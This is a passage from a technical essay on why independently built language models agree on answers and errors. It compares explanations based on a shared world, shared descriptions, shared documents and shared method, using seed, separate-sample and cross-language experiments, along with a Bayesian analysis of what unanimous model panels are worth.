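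The argument rules out a single developer's choices as the explanation, but not shared methods. All four models learned to predict text and were then tuned as assistants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists overlapping data, similar tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes of correlated forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, are hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

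Fukui didn't search any training corpus for the descriptions he blames. He also chose four separate developers partly because they were less likely to share training data, which fits poorly with an explanation based on shared text. His account makes more sense if the cause is similar descriptions rather than shared documents. Missionaries, scholars and encyclopedia writers can all emphasise the sacred uses of a script without copying one another, so the four developers' models could learn the same association from different documents.

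Some of the 172 errors may not be errors. Fukui built the answer key with help from a language model, and he accepts that a historian could reasonably mark the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as religious because people used them to copy Buddhist texts. The key also marks hiragana as having no diacritics, although two small strokes turn the character for "ka" into "ga".

Other errors could come from generalising true facts, as with the seahorse emoji. All four models answered that consonants in Wancho, a script invented in India in 2001, carry a built-in vowel. This is true of most traditional Indian scripts but, according to the answer key, not of Wancho.

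### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Each question in the Colombian-law benchmark has three wrong options, which gives models more ways to disagree. Failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues interpret this as evidence of shared misconceptions, "often driven by an attractive-but-wrong option".

The 87% is hard to interpret because they don't specify how they calculated it. If it is the chance that two failing models give the same wrong answer, random errors would produce 33%. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, random errors would produce 67% when two models fail and 63% when three do, and a question that only one model missed would count as 100%. The result is probably above chance either way, but by very different margins.

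The 15 models also share more than web text. NVIDIA built its Nemotron model from Meta's Llama 3.3, which is also one of the 15. Anthropic, Qwen and Z.AI each have two models in the test. Manrique and colleagues don't give a separate figure for models from different developers.

Some of the failures fit the shared-data explanation well. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which Manrique and colleagues think was too recent for the training data. Seven of the ten hardest open-ended questions required one exact fact, such as the article of a recent statute or the judge who wrote a ruling. Few documents are likely to contain such facts, so every model may fail to learn them.

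But missing text explains only why models fail to answer correctly. If that were the only cause, their wrong answers should be spread over the wrong options, so something else must lead them to the same one. It could be a misconception that Colombian lawyers often write down. It could also be the wording of the options, since a good exam question has wrong answers that sound right to someone with partial knowledge.

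The question format may explain the errors on two of the five questions that every model missed. The correct answer to one was "both" and to the other "none", and Manrique and colleagues observe that models tend to choose a concrete, plausible option instead. This tendency has little to do with Colombian law. Models could have learned it from exam questions on the web or during later tuning.

Even a genuine legal misconception could come from shared documents, such as one inaccurate summary of a statute, or from shared descriptions. To find out which, researchers would have to search the models' training data, which closed developers don't allow, or train new models on altered text.

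## What each explanation predicts

Researchers who train their own models can choose which possible cause of agreement to change. The causes lie along a chain from the world to the model:

world → human descriptions → corpus → trained model ← method

People describe the world, developers collect some of those descriptions into a corpus, and training turns the corpus into a model, so the training method affects only the last step.

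Agreement can arise at any point in this chain. Suppose five models all answer that a defendant has ten days to appeal. The statute may give ten days, so any accurate text about it leads to that answer. If the statute gives fifteen, many lawyers may have independently written "ten" because they remember an older law. All five training corpora may include the same popular guide with a misprint. Or tuning may have taught the models to give the shorter deadline when uncertain, because it is safer advice.

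The five models look the same in all these cases. To tell two causes apart, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. Fukui tried to separate the causes by elimination, but he compared finished models, so he couldn't hold their text fixed or change their methods by a known amount.

Comparing finished models also can't rule out causes other than the world and shared training data. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates and tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Similar training text would produce this pattern, but so would features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. A faulty key is therefore unlikely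 to be the main cause, but the audit doesn't show whether the main cause is the training text or features of the questions.

### Predictions for six designs

The table shows what each explanation predicts about agreement if it is the only cause. Explanations with the same symbol within a row predict the same result, so that row's experimental design can't distinguish between them.

| Design | World | Shared descriptions | Shared documents | Shared method |
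|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples: two corpora from one source, with no document in common | Persist † | Persist † | Fall | Persist † |
| Different languages: each model learns from one language | Persist † | Fall in part | Fall | Persist † |
| Artificial worlds: researchers vary how many rules two worlds share | Follow the change † | Follow the change † | Fall | Persist |
| Altered corpora: one model learns from changed statements | Persist † | Follow the change ‡ | Follow the change ‡ | Persist † |
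| Later events: the outcome came after both training cutoffs | Persist † | Persist † | Fall in part | Persist † |
| No true answer: the question is about something invented or a matter of taste | Fall | Persist † | Persist † | Persist † |

Shared documents are the easiest cause to test, because researchers can remove them. But two models trained on identical documents with different seeds still disagree somewhat, so researchers need to know how much. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures this as the average difference between such models' next-word probabilities. For example, models with different seeds but the same documents might agree on 80% of questions, and models trained on separate samples on 74%, where chance alone would give 30%. Shared documents would then account for 6 of the 50 points above chance. The remaining 44 could come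 from any of the other three causes.

Training each model on a different language removes shared documents but only reduces shared descriptions, because translators carry descriptions from one language to another. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing explanations of why a model represents different languages similarly depend on training it on several languages at once. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models trained separately on different languages will also match, but these explanations do not. Shared methods could also make such models similar, so Zhou and colleagues need their control with shuffled sentences.

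In an artificial world, researchers write the rules and generate the training text from them. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, made pairs of artificial languages with the same higher-level rules, which stand for what a sentence means, and different lower-level rules, which stand for how a language expresses it. They varied how many levels the two languages shared, and representational similarity rose with that number, even between separately trained models. Shared method alone can't explain these differences in similarity, because the method stayed the same throughout.

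However, the result fits both the world explanation and the shared-descriptions explanation. The text in these experiments follows the rules exactly, so learning the text is the same as learning the world. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add text from an artificial writer that gets some of the rules wrong.

Altering a corpus changes the text but not the world, so the world explanation and the shared-data explanation make opposite predictions. But the alteration has to be large enough. If researchers falsify only one sentence about a river, a model could still learn the truth from a thousand others, and both explanations would predict little change.

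*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) avoids this problem by including each mathematical problem twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its text would give the correct solution half the probability. A higher share would fit the world explanation, but it could also arise because correct solutions follow the same rules from problem to problem, unlike random mistakes, and consistent text may be easier to learn. Krestnikov therefore also trained models on wrong solutions that consistently follow a false rule, and in the main tests these models showed no preference for the truth.

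When models forecast later events, they can't be agreeing because they read reports of the outcome, as long as those reports really are missing from the training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, some forecasting errors form bands at the extremes, which could mean that the models had already seen some answers. Even without such leaks, models that learned the same mistaken outlook would agree. Shared forecasts therefore support the world explanation only if they come true more often than forecasts based solely on how often such events happen.

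The world explanation makes a different prediction from all the others only when questions have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, and other models picked the intended option far more often than chance. They note that the models have similar architectures, training text and tuning, so the result doesn't show which of these is responsible. A defender of the world explanation could reply that an invented physics concept has a name made of real words, and that knowledge of real physics may make one option more plausible.

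The world and shared descriptions are the hardest explanations to tell apart. They predict the same results in experiments with separate samples, artificial worlds and later events, and experiments with different languages only partly distinguish them. Evidence for the world explanation therefore has to come from several experimental designs, including at least one in which the true answer differs from the one the text supports.

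### What a unanimous answer is worth

The cause of agreement also determines how much the lawyer in Bogotá should trust five models that agree. Suppose her question has a yes-or-no answer and each model is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that all the models copy one source, which is also right 80% of the time. "Copying" here means anything that makes all the models give the same answer, such as a shared document, a common misconception or a habit from tuning.

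Under Bayes' rule, her odds on "yes" after seeing the models' answers should be her odds before asking multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of getting these answers if the truth is "yes", divided by their probability if the truth is "no".

If the truth is "yes", n independent models all say "yes" with probability 0.8ⁿ, and models that copy all say "yes" with probability 0.8. If the truth is "no", the corresponding probabilities are 0.2ⁿ and 0.2. The models are independent with probability 0.9 and copy with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is

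$$\frac{0.9\times 0.8^{n}+0.1\times 0.8}{0.9\times 0.2^{n}+0.1\times 0.2}$$

For five models, this is 0.3749 divided by 0.0203, or 18.5. Full independence would give 4⁵ = 1,024.

| Models, all in agreement | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 10% chance of copying | Chance that they copied, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 16 | 11.7 | 14% |
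| 3 | 64 | 19.9 | 18% |
| 4 | 256 | 20.9 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18.5 | 25% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 8.8 | 51% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 4.5 | 91% |

At first, each extra model greatly reduces the probability that independent models are all wrong. But the probability that all the models copied a wrong answer stays at 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, however many models the lawyer asks. By the fourth model, that 2% makes up nearly all of the denominator, so asking more models hardly changes it.

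The numerator of the likelihood ratio continues to shrink, because independent models that are right 80% of the time rarely all agree. Ten of them would all be right only 11% of the time, while ten models that copy the same source would always agree. Unanimous agreement among many models is therefore a sign of copying, and the likelihood ratio falls back towards 4, the value for a single source.

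If the lawyer starts with even odds, five unanimous models raise the probability of "yes" to 95%, but ten raise it only to 90%. The result depends heavily on the chance of copying. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, five unanimous models would have a likelihood ratio of about 143, still only a seventh of the value for independent models.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) derived the same effect for evidence in general. In one of their examples, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. A test detects a trace element found in British clay, but it gives the wrong result 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element. On these pots, half of which are Italian, the test is positive 90% of the time.

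If every test is positive and both origins start out equally likely, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five tests. It then falls to 62% after twenty tests and continues towards 50%. A long run of positive results suggests that the pot came from one of these workshops, in which case the test can't show whether it is British.

The lawyer's confidence falls to 80% instead of 50%, because the source her models copy is still informative. Gunn and colleagues get the same 80% when they suppose four in five of the contaminated pots are British. The limit could also be below 50%. If a common misconception makes the copied source right only 30% of the time on some kind of question, unanimity among enough models counts against the answer.

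They also consider a test that retains some accuracy on contaminated pots. As results accumulate, confidence falls for a while and then rises again. Something similar would happen with models that learned from much of the same text but still made some separate judgements, although the lawyer might need to ask a great many models to see this.

The same calculation applies to witnesses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a police line-up is strongly biased towards the suspect. With realistic error rates and even odds of guilt at the start, no number of unanimous identifications raises the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues also use the calculation to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

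In the lawyer's example, a nine-to-one vote is likewise much stronger evidence than a unanimous one. The dissent proves that the models didn't all copy, so the likelihood ratio is 4⁸, or about 65,500, compared with 8.8 for ten models that agree. But this assumes that either all the models copy or none do. If nine could have copied the same source while the tenth answered independently, the nine matching answers would again be weak evidence.

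### Several AI advisers

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, study what people can learn when they put one question to several AI systems. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, and both answers start out equally likely, a unanimous panel is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{K}}$$

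If five advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer has a 99.9% chance of being right, which matches the likelihood ratio of 1,024. But a user can't tell from the vote alone whether all the advisers are right or all are wrong, and correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes far more common.

Independent advisers also disagree more often than a user might expect. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues say a panel has a dissent deficit when it splits much less often than independent advisers would. After allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, which can also reduce dissent, they treat a deficit as evidence that the advisers' errors are connected.

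They simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent panels split, with at least two advisers on each side, 95% of the time. Moderate correlation reduced this to 82.5% and raised the chance that all 14 were wrong from about one in 20 million to one in 2,000. A lack of dissent isn't a fully reliable sign of correlation, because they also constructed a correlated panel that splits more often than an independent one. When a panel does split less often than independence predicts, this shows only that its errors are connected, which could be due to shared documents, shared descriptions or shared method.

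Models can also err together because some questions are harder than others, with no copying at all. *LLMs as a Jury* represents this by giving every question a hidden difficulty, which sets the same probability of a right answer for every model. The models then answer independently. For a yes-or-no question and an average accuracy of 80%, its formula implies that n unanimous models have a likelihood ratio of

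$$\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{0.8k+j}{0.2k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

where ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. In the copying example, ρ is 0.1. If shared difficulty produces the same correlation, five unanimous models have a likelihood ratio of 116 and ten have one of about 1,300. The ratio continues to rise with more models, while copying with the same accuracy and the same correlation gives 18.5 for five and 8.8 for ten.

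An average correlation therefore doesn't tell the lawyer what a unanimous answer is worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses such an average to express how much independent information a panel of n judges provides:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten of its judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The 3.5 figure describes how uncertain the judges' average error rate is, and the paper warns that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. The paper also finds that votes should be counted differently when most judges share errors than when the errors are concentrated in a small group.

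For questions with more than two answers, *LLMs as a Jury* adds the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the same popular wrong answer as the others. From this it calculates a shared-error floor, the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. The measured floor for its panels ranged from 0% on two sets of competition mathematics problems to 14.3% on a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. Counting votes can't reveal these errors, because the panel is unanimous each time.

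## Models trained on separate samples of the same data

If models agree because they share training documents, models trained on corpora with no documents in common should agree less than models trained on the same documents with different seeds.

Researchers could, for example, train two models with different seeds on the same set of rulings from Colombia's Constitutional Court, and two more on separate sets of rulings, each as large as the original set. If the second pair disagreed more than the first, the extra disagreement would come from the difference in documents. Researchers could also train one model on rulings and another on newspaper reports about the law, so that the two learned from different writers as well as different documents.

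### Same documents, different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models. With the original runs, there are now ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All learned from the Pile, an open collection of English documents. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and how the training software combined documents into sequences.

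*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* measured how similar five of these ten runs were at each size. It defines convergence as the negative expected Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two models:

$$\mathrm{conv}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{w}p_A(w)\log\frac{p_A(w)}{p_B(w)}\right]$$

Here p_A(w) and p_B(w) are the probabilities that models A and B give to w as the next word, and the average is over pairs of seeds and passages of text. Suppose that after "It started to", model A gives "rain" 70% and "snow" 30%, while model B gives each 50%. The KL divergence from A to B is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082, and in the other direction it is 0.087. Convergence is the negative of their average, about −0.085. Two identical models would score 0, the highest possible value.

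Similarity between seeds doesn't simply rise during training. It goes through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models learn | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing, so every word is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each word is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding words | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to use text from further back | Rises slowly |

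The models get better at predicting text throughout training, even while they become less similar. They become very similar in the second phase because they all predict words based on frequency without using the context, so a high similarity score can mean that models have learned very little.

Model size matters most in the last phase, when larger models become similar again faster. The smallest models barely become more similar and finish about as far apart as they started.

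The results also depend on the kind of word. Models trained from different seeds converge on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words they end up further apart than at the start of training, and they also diverge more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They were similar at the start only because they gave every word about the same probability, so the divergence doesn't mean that training made them worse at predicting these words. Factual answers usually depend on names, numbers and other content words, so similarity averaged over ordinary text may overstate how often models give the same answer.

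Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on answers directly, using multiple-choice tests. They used Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If chance agreement is 25%, two models that agree on 62.5% of the questions have a kappa of 0.5. On two tests of science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than random guessing. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. So these small models often disagreed even when they were trained on identical documents with identical methods. A kappa of 0.45 between models trained on different documents would therefore be well below perfect agreement but only slightly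 below the level for models trained on the same documents.

Models trained with different seeds can also agree on familiar questions but disagree more often on unusual ones. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes 25 training runs of BERT, an older language model, and compares the models' answers after tuning on standard language tasks. On all but one of the tasks, pairs of models agreed on more than 90% of examples, and agreement was only one or two percentage points lower when the main training used different seeds. The difference was larger on a test with sentences designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. Agreement there was 88% for models with the same main training and 82% for models whose main training used different seeds. The training text didn't determine how a model should handle such cases, so small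 differences between runs had more effect.

### Errors that every seed shares

Larger models depend less on their seeds, but the effect of size is modest. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement in several families of open models, including *DataDecide* (2025), a suite of models from 4 million to 1 billion weights trained on 25 corpora. They estimate from fitted curves that, among the *DataDecide* models trained on C4 or Dolma, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement between seeds by about 30%.

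They also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time, to separate the effects of starting weights and data order, both of which depend on the seed. Changing both produced only about 4% more disagreement than changing the starting weights alone. But data order alone can also produce most of the disagreement. According to their fitted formula, two runs that are identical for the first 0.5% of training, and then receive the remaining data in different orders, end up with about 92% of the usual disagreement. If the runs are identical for the first half of training, they end up with only 37%. A shared early history can therefore make models agree more, which matters when two companies build their models on the same base model.

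Disagreement between seeds also doesn't reveal the errors that all the seeds share. Suppose half the texts about a legal deadline continue with "ten days" and half with "fifteen". One model gives "ten" a probability of 80%, and another gives it 60%. Their average error, measured as KL divergence from the frequencies in the text, is 0.122. Averaging their log-probabilities and renormalizing gives "ten" 71%, with an error of 0.097. Disagreement between the models accounts for only the difference of 0.025, about a fifth of the average error. The other 0.097 comes from a bias towards "ten" that both models share.

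Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the visible share of the error grows with model size, because shared errors shrink faster than disagreement. The estimate depends on how unpredictable text would be even to a perfect model, which nobody knows exactly. A perfect model in this sense would only match the frequencies in the text, so in the example it would give "ten" and "fifteen" equal probability, whichever deadline the statute sets.

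### Same text, different architectures

A common architecture could also make models agree. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests this with Parc, a suite of 18 models trained from six seeds for each of three architectures. One is the transformer, which most language models use. The others, Mamba and RWKV, carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. For each seed, the three architectures received the same passages of OpenWebText, a web corpus, in the same order.

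Michaelov and colleagues then looked at the probabilities the models gave to the actual words in sentences that weren't in the training data. From the 80th training step onwards, the logarithms of these probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 between models, including models with different architectures. So models don't need a common architecture to make similar predictions. Shared method could still contribute to the similarity, because all 18 models were trained to predict the next token.

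The 0.93 correlation may also be less impressive than it sounds. Much of what these models do can be predicted from how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. These quantities explain 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities early in training, and at least half later. Two models that had learned only word frequencies would also be highly correlated. *Convergence and Divergence* adds that two such models could have a correlation near 1 even if one were much more confident than the other, a difference that KL divergence would detect. The Parc models are also small, with 130 to 169 million weights, and each learned from only about two billion tokens.

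### Two sets of faces

The clearest experiment with separate samples is in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023). It used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues took photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, removed duplicates and made two sets with no photograph in common. They trained one network on each set and had both generate images from the same starting noise. They repeated this with sets of different sizes, from a single photograph to 100,000.

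With up to 100 photographs per set, each network memorised its training images and produced near copies of them, so the two networks generated different faces. With 1,000 photographs, the generated faces still resembled particular training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and the faces no longer resembled the closest photographs in either training set.

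Shared documents can't explain this result, because the training sets had none in common. Removing duplicates was important, since a copy of the same photograph in each set would have been a shared document. Duplicates are harder to avoid with text. Alrashed and Orabona's pool of Arabic corpora shrank by 41% when they removed near-duplicates, so a simple random split of a web corpus could put copies of the same page in both halves.

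Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish a model's variance, which is how much the result depends on the particular training sample, from its bias, which is how far the typical result is from the correct one. Two networks that generate the same faces have low variance, but they could still have the same bias.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues demonstrated such a bias with artificial images for which they could work out the best way to remove noise. On some of these images, the networks retained patterns that the best method would have removed. The researchers attribute this to the networks' architecture and training, which favour wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image. Two networks with this bias could make the same mistake even if they were trained on entirely different images.

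The agreement is also weaker on fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with two sets of 100,000 faces and got the same main result, which also held with two other training objectives. They then gave the networks real photographs with varying amounts of noise and compared the directions in which they would change each image. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was high with heavy noise but only 0.55 at the lowest noise level.

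Heavy noise hides almost everything, so a network has to rely on what faces generally look like. With very little noise, only fine details remain to be corrected, and these depended more on the training sample. The networks also performed poorly at low noise levels, where one trained on 100,000 images moved pictures further from the clean originals. The finished faces still looked alike to the eye, so comparing only those would have missed the differences.

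### Separate samples of text

In *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, Krishna (2026) ran a similar experiment with text. Krishna drew pairs of separate samples from three collections (simple stories, Wikipedia and news articles) and trained models to fill in hidden words. The smaller samples had 512 passages of 64 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens, and the larger ones had four times as many.

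One type of program counts which words occur near each other and uses up to four neighbouring words to predict a hidden one. Four times as much text should reduce disagreement between two such programs by 75%, under the usual statistical rule that variance is inversely proportional to sample size. The disagreement fell by only 5% to 40%.

The main reason is how the program handles rare words. If "umbrella" occurs only five times in its sample, the program gives equal weight to its own counts and to general word frequencies. Both programs use the same general frequencies, so only their own counts can make them disagree. After 20 occurrences, the program gives its own counts 80% of the weight. The random variation in those counts has fallen by 75%, but because they now have more weight, disagreement falls by only 36%. If "umbrella" didn't occur in the smaller samples at all, both programs would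 have given the same fallback answer, so more text could make them start to disagree.

Krishna also trained small neural networks on three pairs of samples from each collection. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights and the same number of training steps, so only the text differed. Their disagreement fell much faster:

| Collection | Fall in disagreement, counting program | Fall in disagreement, neural network | Neural disagreement with the larger samples | Neural improvement over word frequencies |
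|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 39% | 73% | 0.050 | 20.8% |
| Wikipedia | 5% | 82% | 0.034 | 3.2% |
| News | 11% | 80% | 0.011 | 1.2% |

The networks trained on news agreed with each other most, but they were hardly better at filling in words than a program that uses only general word frequencies. They may have agreed because they had learned so little, as the Pythia models did early in training. The networks trained on stories had learned the most and disagreed the most. Researchers who compare agreement across corpora therefore also need to report how well each model predicts text.

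The networks' disagreement may have fallen partly because they repeated their training text less, not just because they had more of it. All networks had the same number of training steps, so those with more text went through it fewer times and had less chance to memorise it. Training for longer increased disagreement in all nine combinations of collection and sample size, which fits this explanation. The Wikipedia samples were also not fully separate, because paragraphs from one article could be split between them.

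Krishna describes the neural comparison as only a first test. The networks had two layers, and even the larger samples contained about 131,000 tokens, while each Parc model processed two billion. Neither this experiment nor the one with faces shows how often two large language models would give the same answer if trained on separate documents.

### What separate samples have in common

The experiments with faces and text suggest that models depend less on the particular documents in their samples as the samples grow. Bommasani and colleagues found the same in their small tests with credit records, where sharing records no longer affected joint failures once the samples were large enough. But this would happen even if the source of the samples were wrong.

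Suppose a statute sets a deadline of fifteen days, but in a large archive, 70% of the documents that mention the deadline say ten days and the rest say fifteen. Two models learn from separate random samples of the archive, and each gives the answer that most of the relevant documents in its sample support. If each sample contains one relevant document, the models agree 58% of the time. They agree 73% of the time with five relevant documents each, and 95% of the time with 21. With 101, they almost always agree on ten days, which is wrong.

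No document appears in both samples, yet the models' agreement on a false answer still rises to nearly 100%. Larger samples make both models reproduce the archive more accurately, including its errors about the statute. The experiment with faces has the same limitation. CelebA contains pictures of famous people, selected by photographers and editors. If the people in these pictures smile more than most, two networks trained on separate halves will both learn to generate too many smiles. Using separate samples can therefore rule out shared documents as the cause of agreement, but not similar descriptions in different documents.

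### Samples from different sources

Training models on text from different sources, rather than on separate samples of the same data, can also change who wrote the text and why. However, most comparisons of this kind use models that were already trained and that differ in other ways too.

Michaelov and colleagues compared models trained on OpenWebText with models trained on the Pile. Both groups first followed word frequencies and then relied increasingly on longer sequences of words. Using word counts from the other group's corpus to explain each group's predictions made little difference to the results, so the two corpora have similar enough statistics to be largely interchangeable. That could be because they share documents, or because English writers on the web use words in similar ways.

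*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* compared 67 models from 38 families and found that they largely agreed on which tokens in a document receive the most attention. Each model's correlation with the consensus of the others averaged 0.87. The paper's proposed explanation starts from similar predictions. If two models give nearly the same probabilities to the next token, and small changes in the input don't cause large changes in their outputs, then each input token must also have a similar influence on both models' outputs. Attention roughly tracks this influence. Consistent with this explanation, pairs of models with more similar predictions also had more similar attention. This suggests that similar attention is largely a consequence of similar predictions, so it is weak evidence about whether the predictions are similar because of the world or because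 of shared text.

DataDecide would allow a better test. It trained models of the same sizes on each of 25 corpora, with several seeds, to find out which corpus produces the best model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement between seeds within C4 and within Dolma, but not between a model trained on C4 and one trained on Dolma. No published study seems to have compared the answers of DataDecide models trained on different corpora.

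Such a study would measure agreement between models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, and then how far it falls when the corpora differ. Suppose kappa is 0.50 for models trained on the same corpus, 0.48 for models whose corpora share half their documents, and 0.47 for models whose corpora share almost none. Shared documents would then explain very little of the agreement. If kappa instead fell to 0.40 and then to 0.25, shared documents could explain much of the agreement, although corpora with few documents in common may also have less similar writers and subjects. Researchers would need to measure the overlap between each pair of corpora, including near-duplicates, and report agreement on errors separately.

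The models' small size would limit what the study could show. Van der Wal and colleagues used eight tests, and on four of them Pythia models of every size they tested did no better than guessing, so those questions would reveal little about shared knowledge. The largest DataDecide models have about 2.4 times as many weights as the largest of these Pythia models, so some of those questions may be too hard for them too. The study would work best on questions that the models answer better than chance but still often get wrong.

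## Models trained on different languages

A model trained only on German text and one trained only on Japanese text share almost no training sentences, but both learn about the same planets, chemical elements and wars. Comparing them is therefore a natural experiment in which the documents differ while the world they describe stays largely the same. The writers also differ more than they would between two samples of one archive, since most German and Japanese authors read different newspapers and went to different schools.

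The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause of agreement. Writers favour subjects close to home, so a Spanish corpus contains more about Colombian courts than a Finnish one does. Translators carry misconceptions as well as facts between languages, so shared descriptions remain a possible cause of any match.

### From word maps to whole models

Researchers had noticed the match by 2013 in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to occur near it. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) learned embeddings for each language separately, then used a small bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map between them. Between English and Spanish, the map's five best candidates included the right translation almost 90% of the time.

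*Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) gives a reason to expect models trained on different languages to agree. If meaning lies in the distances between words, those distances should be similar in every language, as long as the texts express similar content. Texts can express similar content because they describe the same world or because their writers describe it in the same way.

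Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, extended the idea from words to whole models. They trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese Wikipedia text, then fitted a rotation between each pair on 10,000 translated sentences. The rotations matched words and new sentences well, though less well for distant languages. Relative to models trained on both languages at once, the rotated representations did better at analysing grammar than at recognising names of people and places, which matters here because most factual answers involve names.

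All five models learned from Wikipedia, whose language editions cover many of the same subjects. Wu and colleagues tested how much this overlap matters, but only in models trained on two languages together. When they replaced the non-English Wikipedia text with ordinary web text, the average score for recognising names fell by 6.2 points, and the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 1.4.

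### Thirty-six pairs of languages

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with models that predict the next word. They used Goldfish, a collection of 1,154 small models for 350 languages (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024). Each model was trained on one language and has its own vocabulary. Chang and colleagues adjusted the amount of training text for the writing system, because some languages need more bytes than others for the same content. Khmer, for example, needs about 3.9 times as many as English.

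Zhou and colleagues compared models that were each trained on one of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each model had 125 million weights and was trained on the equivalent of a gigabyte of English text. Across the 36 language pairs, the average CKA was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 after shuffling. Translations scored higher than shuffled sentences for every pair and at every layer. For individual words, the scores were 0.38 when matched to their translations and 0.03 after shuffling.

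The published figures aren't entirely consistent. With a simpler way of averaging over a sentence, the main results give 0.72 and 0.15, while the 36 pairs in the appendix average 0.79 and 0.23. The gap is almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.56.

Similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 megabytes to a gigabyte, and it was higher between models that predicted their own languages better. Zhou and colleagues point out that the Platonic hypothesis predicts this. The shared-descriptions explanation also predicts it, because a better model captures more of what the writers of two languages have in common.

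The Goldfish models share an architecture and a training recipe, which could make them more alike. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of about a billion weights from different research groups: Pythia (English), Zh-Pythia (Chinese), Tucano (Portuguese), Bielik (Polish) and Minerva (Italian). The average CKA was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 after shuffling.

This comparison is less controlled. The two Pythia models have the same architecture, and Bielik has the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of models that Alibaba trained on many languages. If Bielik's training also started from Qwen2.5's weights, Bielik would not be a test of separate training. Leaving Bielik out raises the average to 0.76, so the result doesn't depend on it.

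### Rotating one model onto another

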